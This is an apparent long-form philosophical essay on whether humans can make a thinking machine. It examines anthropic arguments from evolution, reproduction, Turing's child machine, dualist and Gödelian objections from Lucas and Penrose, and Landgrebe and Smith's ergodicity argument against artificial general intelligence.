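This is a serious objection to using human evolution as a measure of how hard it is to produce intelligence. The making step still holds, because success on even one planet in 10^1000 proves that a physical process can produce a thinking being. But if evolution needed that much luck, its success is no reason to think that engineers would find a design for intelligence by searching for one, which weakens the ability step.

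How much the effect weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. He creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 if it lands heads, and a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. Someone who knows all this then discovers that they are in one of the first ten rooms.

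Under one rule, the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some suitable group. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin lands heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it lands tails, so the discovery favours heads by 100 to 1 and gives heads a probability of 100/101. Another rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, adds that a person's existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so on this rule it was already 100 times as likely as heads before the person learned their room number. The discovery cancels that advantage and leaves heads and tails equally likely.

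The Self-Indication Assumption almost completely restores the evolutionary argument. If intelligence evolves easily, far more planets would have observers, so the assumption strongly favors easy evolution. Shulman and Bostrom say that someone who accepts the assumption should bet heavily on easy evolution even if all the other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times more probable. But the assumption also implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like themselves should become certain of it, which makes it a risky basis for the argument.

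### Evidence that the effect does not cancel

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, with intelligent beings as the reference class, the fact that humans evolved is not evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. But the selection effect guarantees only that each step towards human intelligence happened once, among our ancestors. It doesn't guarantee that similar steps happened in other animals, so the cases where they did are evidence.

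The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. The line leading to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Complex learning therefore seems not very hard to evolve once an animal has a simple nervous system.

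Luck may still have played a part at several points in the evolution of human intelligence. Shulman gives three readings of the animal evidence in a set of slides on the same problem. Human intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, there may be a hard step between crows and humans, or the wormlike ancestor may have had, by extraordinary luck, a type of brain that was unusually easy to extend. The third reading is hard to rule out because octopuses, crows and elephants all inherited their nervous systems from that ancestor, so their success is not fully independent of ours. The absence of a second species with human abilities doesn't settle the matter, since the first species to get that far may prevent others from following.

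The timing of evolution provides some more evidence. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, imagined someone with one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The easiest lock takes a hundredth of an hour on average and the hardest takes 100 hours. Among people who succeed, the average times for the three hardest locks are about the same, because anyone who took the usual time on one of them would have run out of time. Successful people would average 0.2 or 0.3 hours even on a lock that normally took a million years. We therefore can't judge from these times how hard each lock is, but we can learn something about how many hard locks there are. If there are many, a successful person will usually finish just before the hour ends.

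Life on Earth has had roughly 4.4 billion years and may have another 1.1 billion before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, so intelligence arrived about four fifths of the way through. If intelligence required n hard steps in sequence, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to t^n. Among planets where intelligence evolves before the habitable period ends, the fraction where it evolves within the first four fifths of that period is 0.8^n. That fraction is 21 percent for seven hard steps, the figure Shulman and Bostrom report from Hanson, and about 1 percent for twenty. Intelligence is therefore unlikely to have required dozens of wildly improbable steps, but the timing would look the same if one of a few steps had been almost impossible.

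The physicist Brandon Carter used how late intelligence appeared on Earth to argue that it is rare. There is no obvious reason why the time intelligence typically takes to evolve should be close to the time a planet stays habitable. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than that, it would probably have appeared on Earth long ago. Carter concluded that it probably takes much longer, and that most planets like Earth never produce it.

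Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect does "not cripple" the evolutionary argument. That seems right, though only a modest argument remains under the Self-Sampling Assumption. The evidence is strongest for the period after nervous systems appeared, which is probably also the period that matters most to engineers, because they don't have to invent cells. Even if evolution produced intelligence by luck, engineers can examine working brains, so they don't have to find the design by the same kind of search.

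### From evolution's success to ours

Even if evolution needed no great luck, we still need a reason to think engineers would succeed too. One suggestion is that they could rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate how much computing power this would take. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. They multiplied this by ten to allow for other animals, giving 10^25. The simplest neuron models need about 1,000 calculations per simulated second. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year would therefore require about 10^37 calculations per second.

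Their full estimate, which allowed for other models of the neuron, ran from 10^31 to 10^44. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16. A computer a million times faster would still be a billion times too slow for the lowest estimate. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting directly for intelligence and ignoring traits like resistance to parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce it by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

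The alternative is to argue that if blind evolution solved the problem without great luck, the problem can't be extremely difficult for people. This argument needs a separate premise about how good people are at solving such problems. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the premise must not be too strong, because someone confident enough in human engineers could conclude, without using evolution as evidence, that they will build a thinking machine.

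### Parents make thinking beings

Luck is not an issue for the argument from reproduction, because human parents reliably produce thinking beings. In its strongest form, the argument starts from the fact that a child's brain consists of ordinary matter, most of which was recently food. Two people set off the process that organises this matter, and nothing in the process appears to break the laws of physics. People had been having children for thousands of generations before anyone knew what a neuron was. The argument concludes that making a mind requires neither a supernatural power, such as the power to bestow souls, nor an understanding of how brains or minds work.

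In 1950, Turing answered people who thought that building a thinking machine would usurp God's power to create souls. He wrote that it would do so no more than "the procreation of children" does, because in either case people would only be providing "mansions" for souls that God creates. He called this mere speculation and said theological arguments did not impress him. Still, the reply is useful because it accepts his opponents' assumptions for the sake of argument. Even if thinking requires a soul, parents don't supply one, so the makers of a machine might not have to either.

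James Rovira, a literary scholar, objected to this kind of comparison in *Nishimura, Busa and ?* (Rovira, Benzon and jkrybicki, 2023), an exchange on a digital humanities mailing list. Another member had quoted Makoto Nishimura, a Japanese biologist who exhibited a giant robot in 1928 and called artificial humans nature's grandchildren. Rovira answered that "we father children but we build computers." He argued that pregnancy proceeds without conscious control and does not depend on the parents' skill, whereas a chair or a computer works well only if its makers know what they are doing and control the process.

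The first half of this objection is correct and very damaging. A fertilised egg is already a living cell, with machinery that took billions of years to evolve. It divides repeatedly, and some of its descendants become neurons. Parents start this process roughly as someone starts a photocopier, and a person who photocopies a poem hasn't shown that they could write one. Parents show that thinking beings can come into existence by physical means, which supports the making step, but they don't show that anyone can construct one. Reproduction always begins with living cells, so it provides no evidence for the materials step. Siegfried, in Markley's dialogue, inadvertently concedes the difference when he says that his metal and plastic humans will be "creatures that could never arise in nature".

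But Rovira goes too far in the second half. The brewers who knew nothing of yeast had to control their process, but not to understand it. Birth itself also seems not to matter, as the atom-for-atom copy of Roy suggested. In a passage that McIntosh quotes with approval in a commentary on his paper, Dennett argues that a group of cells that was born could in principle have had all the same properties without being born, except the historical fact of having been born.

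In discussing how people might go beyond human-level intelligence, Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. He notes that reproduction is not obviously extendible, since getting better at sex does not produce more intelligent children, though genetic engineering might one day change that. His point is not an objection to making a machine as intelligent as a human, but it does show how little control parents have. They can repeat the process without learning how to do it differently, whereas someone who writes a program can usually find a way to improve it.

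### Turing's exclusion and the child machine

Turing found it hard to define "machine" in a way that met three conditions. He wanted to allow every kind of engineering technique, to allow machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked because their methods were largely experimental, and to exclude "men born in the usual manner". He considered requiring all the engineers to be of the same sex. He rejected this because he thought a complete person could probably be grown from a single skin cell, and people would not be inclined to call that constructing a thinking machine. He therefore dropped the first condition and allowed only digital computers.

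His difficulty is a real problem for the reproduction argument. If anything people produce by physical means counts as a machine, the argument succeeds, but only because children then count as machines. If the definition excludes growth from living cells, childbirth is no longer an example of making a thinking machine, and the argument has to show that some other method would work.

Later in the article, Turing noted that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. So instead of writing a program to imitate an adult, he suggested writing one to imitate a child and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would make the program fairly easy to write.

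Turing expected the first attempts to fail. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change its design and try again. He compared the design to hereditary material, the changes to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He thought this process should be quicker than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will correct it.

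The teacher would use punishment signals to make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and reward signals to make it more likely. These signals convey very little information, so the machine would also need a language in which to receive orders. Turing argued that it would not need legs or even eyes. He cited Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American author, who became highly educated because she and her teacher found a way to communicate in both directions. He had taught a simple machine a few things himself, but he considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

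Turing pointed out that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. This is the part of the reproduction argument that carries over to computers. Parents and teachers change a child's mind without being able to read its neurons, and a programmer could likewise set up a learning process without working out in advance what the machine would learn. According to *Child machines* (Proudfoot, 2017), Turing would have said that the machine had grown up once it modified its own instructions and made its own choices. He thought people would then have to regard it as intelligent. He also thought the programmer should not claim credit for the machine's independent discoveries, just as a teacher doesn't claim credit for a pupil's.

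### How long is the design of a human being?

The size of the human genome seems to support Turing's hope that a child's mind would take little programming. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the chemical "letters" of DNA. Each position holds one of four letters, which two bits can encode, so the whole sequence takes about 6.2 billion bits. That is 775 megabytes, a little more than an ordinary compact disc holds. Most human cells carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are so similar that the second adds little information.

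The human genome holds only about six times the billion binary digits of storage that Turing thought would be enough to play his imitation game. Mind Matters' *A Neuroscientist on Why We Can Build Human-like Brains* describes an estimate by Manuel Brenner, a theoretical neuroscientist, that the part of the genome that specifies the brain is much smaller, at 25 million bytes. Brenner compared this with the roughly 10^15 connections in the adult neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Even one bit for each connection would fill 125 terabytes, about 160,000 times the size of the whole genome, so DNA can't contain a list of the brain's connections. Brenner inferred that there must be a simpler way of specifying the brain, and took this as a sign that human-like AI might be easier than people suppose.

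Brenner had mentioned that a tomato has 7,000 more genes than a human. Mind Matters, which argues for human exceptionalism, concluded instead that genes do not contain what matters about human beings. But the number of genes is a poor measure of what they do, just as a long computer program may do less than a short one. Brenner's inference is sound, though limited. The genome must contain something like rules for growing a brain that can learn, and one rule can shape a huge number of connections.

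What the calculation leaves out is the thing that reads the rules. The score of a piano sonata may take up only twenty pages, but that is because the composer can rely on there being pianos and pianists. Mathematicians have a precise version of this point. The complexity of an object x relative to a machine U, written K_U(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes U produce x. If V is another universal computer, then

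K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c,

where c is the length of a program that makes V imitate U. For long enough descriptions c is negligible, but for any particular object it could be larger than everything else put together.

For a human being, the first "machine" is a living egg in a womb. The egg contains the molecules that copy DNA, read it and turn its instructions into proteins. It also contains mitochondria, which supply energy, and an arrangement of chemicals that helps start development. The mother's body then supplies oxygen, food and hormones for nine months. An engineer with only the genome's 775 megabytes would have to provide all of this or write a computer program with the same effect, and nobody knows how long that program would be.

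Upbringing adds more information. If a child hears 10,000 words a day for ten years, that makes 36.5 million words, or about 219 megabytes at six bytes each. This is more than a quarter of the size of the genome, and it doesn't include anything the child sees or touches.

Much of the genome also has nothing to do with thinking, and a machine would not need instructions for making a liver. So 775 megabytes is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the design of a thinking machine. But the figure does make it less plausible that a designer would have to specify every connection in an adult brain, since the genome doesn't.

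### Between begetting and building

Biologists are doing more of the work of reproduction, so the difference between having a child and constructing one is becoming a matter of degree. Cloning is a small step in this direction. To produce Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, scientists put the nucleus of an adult sheep's udder cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. They chose the genome but relied on the egg to express it and on another sheep to carry the lamb. This is close to Turing's skin-cell example, except that he imagined starting from a single cell, and cloning still needs an egg and a womb. In 2025, researchers at Oregon Health & Science University came closer by using the nuclei of human skin cells to make eggs that sperm could fertilise. They also started with donated eggs, and most of the embryos soon stopped developing.

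Researchers can make embryo models from stem cells, without an egg or sperm. They choose the cells and the conditions in the dish, and the cells arrange themselves into something like an early embryo. By 2022, mouse models had developed a beating heart and the beginnings of a brain. In 2025 the International Society for Stem Cell Research ruled out growing human models of this kind to the point where they might survive as babies, so this work may stop for ethical reasons well before it reaches a biological limit.

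Making synthetic genomes is closer to construction in another way, because chemists write the DNA themselves. In 2010 a team led by Craig Venter built the genome of a bacterium, about a million base pairs long, and used it to take over a cell of a related species. In 2025 an international group finished a synthetic version of the last of yeast's sixteen chromosomes, and the Wellcome Trust began funding a British project to develop tools for writing human chromosomes. The human genome is more than 250 times as long as yeast's, so writing one would be a large undertaking, but nothing in the process is obviously supernatural.

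A person made from a synthetic genome would be the kind of deliberately made thinking being that Wrede allowed for, and excellent evidence for the making step. But in all of this work, living cells still read the DNA and build the tissue. Further progress of this kind would produce a living human being by a more artificial route, without showing whether anything made of silicon could think. Some people in the AI industry expect to leave biology behind altogether. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner whose host told his guests that they were the last generation who would need to reproduce biologically, because people could upload their consciousness instead. His prediction depends on the materials step, and no advance in embryology would establish it.

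### Making without understanding

The British philosopher Colin McGinn has argued that humans may be permanently unable to understand how brains produce consciousness. He thinks that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that we may be unable to form the concepts needed to grasp it, just as a dog cannot grasp algebra. We observe experiences through introspection and neurons by examining brains, but neither method shows us both, and he suspects that neither will ever give us the idea that connects them.

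Evolution produced conscious beings without understanding anything, and parents produce them without a theory of consciousness. Understanding therefore doesn't have to come before making, which weakens McGinn's view as an objection to the ability step. Even if McGinn is entirely right, people could still make a conscious machine, perhaps by copying a brain in great detail or by teaching something like Turing's child machine. *The annotation game* (2009), a critique of Turing's article, would accept any dynamic system as a candidate for thinking, provided that people "design and understand" it. A machine nobody could understand would fail that condition, but it could still think.

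Ignorance would still make the builder's job harder. Parents don't need to know which features of a brain matter, because the cells copy all of them. A builder working in silicon has to leave most of them out, and without a theory can only guess which are safe to omit. For reasoning and problem-solving, the builder can test each guess by giving the machine problems. Consciousness has no comparable test, as Roy's jukebox machine showed. So if McGinn is right, people might build a conscious machine and never be able to confirm it.

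## The view that thought is not physical or not computable

### Descartes's two tests

Descartes expected a machine's behaviour to reveal that it was a machine, so the lack of a test for consciousness would not have worried him. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he described the bodies of humans and animals as machines made by God. He thought nobody could tell a mechanical monkey with the right organs from a real one, but that a mechanical human, however lifelike, would fail two tests.

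Descartes's first test is conversation. He allowed that a machine might utter words, and even cry out that it was hurt when touched in a particular place, but he denied that it could arrange words in new ways to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even very dull people can. His second test is general competence. He thought a machine might do some tasks better than people, as a clock does in measuring time, but would fail at others, and that these failures would show it did not act from understanding.

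He based both predictions on the claim that reason is a universal instrument that helps in every kind of situation, whereas a mechanical part needs a particular arrangement for each action. He thought it practically impossible for a machine to contain enough arrangements for every situation in life. He concluded that the rational soul cannot come from matter and that God must therefore create it specially.

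This is a good argument against a machine with a separate part for each reply. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words there are 10^30 strings of ten words, and if one in a trillion made sense, the builder would still have to prepare for a billion billion remarks. But a mechanism can follow a general rule. Blaise Pascal began work on an adding machine five years after the *Discourse* appeared, and such a machine with eight number wheels can do thousands of trillions of different sums because it carries digits the same way every time. In a universal computer, the same parts can follow any set of rules that fits in its memory. Rules for conversation might still have been too hard for anyone to find, but that would be an objection to the ability step and wouldn't show that thought needs something non-physical.

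### The theological objection

Turing considered a religious argument that reaches Descartes's conclusion without any tests. It holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and that God has given a soul to every man and woman but not to any other animal or to machines, so no animal or machine can think. Turing rejected all of this but replied in theological terms, saying that the argument seriously restricts God's omnipotence. He granted that God cannot make one equal to two, but argued that God could give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit, though presumably only along with a mutation that gave the elephant a brain good enough to serve the soul. Turing thought the same reasoning applied to machines, though he admitted that people would find this harder to accept.

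Most philosophers have considered the theological objection weak, but Bringsjord (2010), in *God, souls, and Turing*, defended it and concluded that Turing's reply fails. The reply does have a gap, because the objection concerns what God has done and Turing answered with what God could do. A believer can agree that God could give a computer a soul and still think, because of scripture or tradition, that he never will. God's omnipotence therefore shows only that a thinking machine is logically possible. Turing seems to have seen this, since he went on to say that the issue was whether God would consider the circumstances suitable.

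A believer could also say that a computer with a soul would no longer be a machine. First Things' *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (1999) defines a machine as a system that can be described completely by the motions and changes of its physical parts, and infers that if God changed a machine's state, it would stop being a machine. This is mostly a dispute about the word "machine", since the engineers would still have built the body of something that thinks. People with souls would not be machines by this definition either, but they could still have thinking children.

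*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI from two Vatican departments, states that AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". Unlike Descartes, it accepts that a machine can produce text that nobody can distinguish from human writing. It objects that Turing's test ignores how the machine produces its answers.

The note also disagrees with Descartes about the soul. It teaches that spirit and matter form a single nature in a human being, and that the human spirit does not normally know anything without the body. Human intelligence develops through sensation, emotion, illness, friendship and moral choice, while AI lacks a body and learns from data. These are good reasons to think that current systems differ greatly from people, but they would count for less against a robot that grew up among people and learned as a child does. The Vatican says only that AI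 "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment. Its teaching that the intellect belongs to the soul would apply to the robot too, but this again raises the question of which bodies God would consider suitable for a soul.

### An argument for dualism from squirrels and chatbots

Dualism is the view that the mind, or some part of it, is not physical. It does not require religious belief, and there are philosophical arguments for it. Alexander Pruss (2025), a philosopher and dualist, has tentatively suggested one that uses AI as evidence. He starts from the claims that octopuses and squirrels are conscious, that technologically advanced aliens would be, and that current large language models (the systems behind chatbots) are not.

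If the claims about animals and aliens are true, consciousness can occur in very different kinds of body. Pruss thinks functionalism is the best explanation of this for anyone who believes minds are wholly physical. But language models probably have more sophisticated general intelligence than squirrels. So a version of functionalism broad enough to imply that squirrels and aliens are conscious would also imply that language models are, which contradicts the fourth claim. A dualist can accept all four claims by supposing that all and only intellectually sophisticated living things have souls.

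Someone who rejects souls might say instead that consciousness requires life. Pruss replies that, on a purely physical view, the boundary between living and non-living things is fuzzy, and consciousness should not have a fuzzy boundary. God or a law of nature, however, could set an exact threshold for receiving a soul.

A functionalist can fairly easily answer that consciousness depends on some function other than general intelligence. A squirrel feels hunger, keeps track of its body and acts to stay alive, while a language model might do none of these things however well it writes. Someone could instead tie consciousness to nerve cells, which squirrels and octopuses both have. The imaginary aliens would then be the only difficult case, and our opinions about them are weak evidence. Consciousness also may not have a sharp boundary, since people waking from an anaesthetic seem to regain it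 gradually.

If Pruss is right, his hypothesis blocks the materials step of the argument, but it does not block the making step. An organism that biologists designed and grew from cells would meet his condition for having a soul if it became intelligent enough.

### Minds that follow laws

Dualism by itself leaves open which bodies have minds. Brian Cutter, in *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, points out that anyone who expects the next human embryo to receive a soul already believes in some regularity by which bodies of the right kind get souls. This is true even if God creates each soul individually, as long as he does so reliably. If the right kind of body is one whose parts work together as a human brain's do, a computer might get a soul too.

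Cutter considers a future AI with all our abilities and an internal organisation broadly like a brain's. He argues that if people have souls, we should put the probability that such an AI has one above about a quarter, though he wouldn't put it high. He compares the AI with intelligent aliens made of green goo. If we met them and knew that we had souls, it would be unreasonable to dismiss the idea that they had souls too. To treat the AI differently, an opponent must name something that souls require and that the aliens have but the AI lacks.

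Pruss's requirement of life fits that description. But the opponent also needs good grounds for thinking that souls require life, and these are hard to find. Every uncontroversial case of a mind so far has been in a living creature that is made of cells, has a brain and descends from earlier creatures. Since these features have always occurred together, we cannot tell from experience which of them matter.

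Chalmers, whose sympathy for dualism concerns consciousness and not souls, relies on a law of the same kind, his principle of organisational invariance. Under it, any two systems with the same causal organisation, whether brains or computers, have the same kind of experience.

Chalmers's main argument extends Siegfried's neuron-by-neuron replacement. He supposes that a patient's experience fades as artificial parts replace the neurons. Halfway through, the patient looks at a ripe tomato and has only a dim, pinkish experience. But the brain's organisation is unchanged, so the patient sincerely reports a vivid red. Chalmers finds it very implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience, and concludes that the experience would not fade. Like Siegfried, he assumes that the artificial parts can do everything the neurons did.

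Pruss argued in 2020 that there is probably no law of nature by which a system's abstract organisation produces a mind. He noted that no known law leads from abstract organisation to a particular physical result. If one did, simulating the heating of water might make real water boil. He allowed, though, that a law linking organisation to minds was a serious option for dualists. His argument is not much evidence against such a law, because if dualism is true, consciousness is unlike anything the known laws describe, and a law linking it to living brains would be just as unprecedented.

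Another kind of dualism, if true, would be an obstacle to reproducing thought in a computer. Many dualists believe that the soul does some of the thinking and then moves the body. If so, a program that reproduced only the physical brain would leave out part of the thinking, and would probably behave differently from a person. This view can be tested, because it requires some neurons to fire when their physical causes alone would not make them fire. Nobody has found such neurons, though nobody has observed a whole human brain closely enough to rule them out.

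### Gödel's theorem

Other critics accept that thinking is physical but deny that a computer could do it. Their best-known argument uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a computer could check any proof that uses them. Let F be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and suppose that F is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

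1. Give every formula and every proof in F a code number. Claims about what F can prove then become claims about whole numbers, which F can express.
2. Use the code to construct a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G.
3. Suppose that F did contain a proof of G. Then G would be false. F could also check the proof by arithmetic and so prove that it exists, which amounts to proving the opposite of G. F would then be inconsistent.
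4. So if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G, and G is therefore true.

Adding G to the axioms doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged system has its own unprovable sentence. A second theorem follows from the first. The reasoning above can be formalized in F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which the first theorem rules out if F is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

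### Lucas and Penrose

J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows the mind is not a machine. Suppose someone claims that a certain computer is an exact model of Lucas's mind. The statements it can prove form a system F, and Lucas can construct the sentence G for F. The computer cannot prove G, but Lucas can see that it is true by following Gödel's reasoning. So the computer is not a model of his mind. If the opponent produces a better computer, Lucas can repeat the argument.

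Penrose defended a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and drew a conclusion about physics from it. The physicist John Collins explains the argument with Turing's halting theorem in *On the Compatibility Between Physics and Intelligent Organisms* (2001). Suppose a program T receives the code of another program and looks for a proof that the other program will run forever when given its own code. T stops if, and only if, it finds a correct proof. If T stopped when given its own code, it would have correctly proved that it does not stop, which is a contradiction. So T runs forever without finding the proof. But we have just proved that T runs forever, so we appear to know something that T cannot prove.

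Penrose then observes that present theories of physics are computable and seem to underlie all of chemistry and biology. If they were complete, a gigantic program could simulate a human mathematician. The simulated mathematician would be subject to the halting theorem, and Penrose believes that real mathematicians are not. He infers that physics must contain an undiscovered process that no computer can simulate. If he is right, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is false.

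### Do mathematicians escape the theorem?

Turing had answered an argument of this kind eleven years before Lucas's article. He granted that, for any given computer, there is a yes-or-no question that it will answer wrongly or not at all. But he pointed out that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that someone who finds a question that defeats one machine has not defeated them all, since another might answer it correctly. This last point doesn't quite answer Lucas, who has to beat only the one machine that is supposed to be him. The lack of any proof that people are exempt from such limits is a more serious problem for his argument.

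The weak point is Lucas's claim to see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To do better than the computer, Lucas has to know that F is consistent. Mathematicians are confident that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but a program that matched all of a person's mathematical reasoning might be far too long and complicated for anyone to judge whether it is.

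Experts have been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction. If human mathematical reasoning is also inconsistent, Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. If it is consistent, people may still be unable to know that it is.

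Lucas replied that people abandon a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. But a programmer can write a program that withdraws a claim when it detects a conflict, so this ability does not distinguish people from computers. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley showed in 1962 that Lucas had a limit of his own, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Other people can see that the sentence is true and assert it, but Lucas would contradict himself by doing so. This does not show that other people have a non-mechanical power that Lucas lacks.

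Penrose's argument has the same weakness, because it requires T to stop only when it has found a *correct* proof. A program that simulated a real mathematician would sometimes accept an incorrect proof, so it would not be T. Given its own code, it might make a mistake and stop, and no contradiction would follow. In 1994 Penrose stated his conclusion more carefully, saying that mathematicians do not use any procedure they could know to be sound. They could still use an unsound procedure, or a sound one that they could never recognise as sound. Penrose argued that both were implausible, but few logicians agreed.

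Collins objects to a different part of the argument. The halting theorem applies to programs that receive all their input at the start and then run alone. A working mathematician asks questions along the way, perhaps to find out what an employer meant by a problem, and a program that behaved like a mathematician would do the same. Someone could record the answers in a trial run and play them back in a second run, but the recordings would then be part of the machine. Because the theorem to be proved is about the machine itself, the theorem would change too, and the program might ask different questions. The proof of the halting theorem fails if the program doing the proving differs by even one bit from the program the theorem is about.

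This argument is ingenious, but a defender of Penrose can reply to it. The employer is also a physical being, so a large enough program could simulate both the employer and the mathematician. The simulated employer could then answer whatever questions came up, without anyone having to record anything. Collins is more convincing when he says that reasoning about the real world should survive small differences between the world and the mathematics. Penrose's argument requires mathematicians who never accept a false proof, and no such mathematicians exist.

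### If Penrose is right

Even if the argument succeeded, computers could still do a great deal. Humans have proved only a finite number of theorems, and a computer could in principle print them all. So the claim has to be about what mathematicians could prove given unlimited time. A computer might be unable to prove all of that and still match people at every task that anyone actually sets. Penrose's view is a greater threat to the idea that a computer could reproduce the processes of human thought.

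Roger Penrose's view is consistent with the premise that thought is physical. He proposed that thought depends on a non-computable physical process involving the effect of gravity on quantum states. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that this process takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons and other cells. Many physicists doubt that the necessary quantum states could last long enough in a warm brain. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that they would break down within about a tenth of a trillionth of a second, while a neuron takes around a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and his colleagues disputed the calculation.

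If the process exists, a digital computer could not reproduce human thought, but engineers might still build another device that uses the process, as Chalmers replied to Penrose. Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that such a device would need living cells, because the theorem is about formal systems, not materials. The process might depend on some feature of living tissue that nobody can copy, but only experiments could show that.

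## The view that the brain is physical but cannot be modelled

Penrose had to suppose an undiscovered physical process to argue that computers cannot reproduce human thought. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reach the same conclusion without supposing one. They are strict materialists, so they accept that the brain is physical. They object that a computer can only run a model, and that nobody will ever obtain an adequate model of a human being.

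The essay defends their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), which argued that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. The reasoning runs:

1. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only by running a mathematical model of the system.
2. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
3. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
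4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

Faster computers would make no difference to this argument, because what the engineers lack is the model.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour people can describe in explicit equations. A complex system exchanges energy with its surroundings and does not settle into equilibrium. Its parts affect one another, its response to an event depends on the context, and it has no fixed set of possible states. In a conversation, for instance, each remark changes the context and may change what the speakers are trying to do.

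They accept that partial models of complex systems exist and count large language models as examples. But they think intelligence requires the whole system to work, and point out that drugs and brain diseases can impair thinking by disrupting only part of the system.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, observes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) that the book comes close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model well enough to predict. He adds that a textbook on complex systems, which the book cites, describes them as algorithmic. If "complex" means "impossible to model", the second step is true by definition, but the third assumes what Landgrebe and Smith need to prove about the brain. They need a separate reason to think that brains cannot be modelled, and their main one is that brains are not ergodic.

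### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Turing's wheel is ergodic when it clicks round without interruption. A single wheel spends a third of its time in each position, and of thousands of wheels started at random, about a third are in each position at any moment. A coin tossed once and left on the table is not ergodic. In a large collection of such coins, about half show heads, but each coin shows heads all the time or never.

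The formal definition starts with a set of possible states and a rule T that takes each state to the next without changing the overall probabilities of the states. The system is ergodic if every group of states that T neither enters nor leaves has a probability of 0 or 1, so that the system does not divide into separate regions. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in such a system, for almost every starting state x,

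[f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] / n → E[f] as n grows.

Here f is any quantity with a finite average, and E[f] is its average over all the states. If f is 1 when the wheel's lamp is lit and 0 when it is not, both sides equal one third.

Landgrebe and Smith take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor is

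½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

which looks like a gain of 5 percent a round. But over many rounds a player gets about as many wins as losses, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical growth factor for a single round is therefore √0.9, or about 0.95, a loss of about 5 percent.

Suppose each player starts with 100 dollars. After two rounds a player has 225, 90, 90 or 36 dollars, with equal chances. The average is 110.25 dollars, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average has risen to about 13,150 dollars, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. Only about 14 percent of players are ahead, and a few extremely lucky ones keep the average up. The average is therefore a very misleading guide to what is likely to happen to any one player.

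### What this means for learning from past data

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A typical learning program adjusts itself to reduce its average error on a set of examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the program's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. Its makers hope that the error will also be low on cases the program has not met. Statistical theory supports this hope if the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. If the process that produces them is non-ergodic, Landgrebe and Smith argue, the new cases will come from a different distribution, and good results in training guarantee nothing. They hold that human intelligence and its surroundings are always like this, so nobody can collect an adequate sample of human behaviour.

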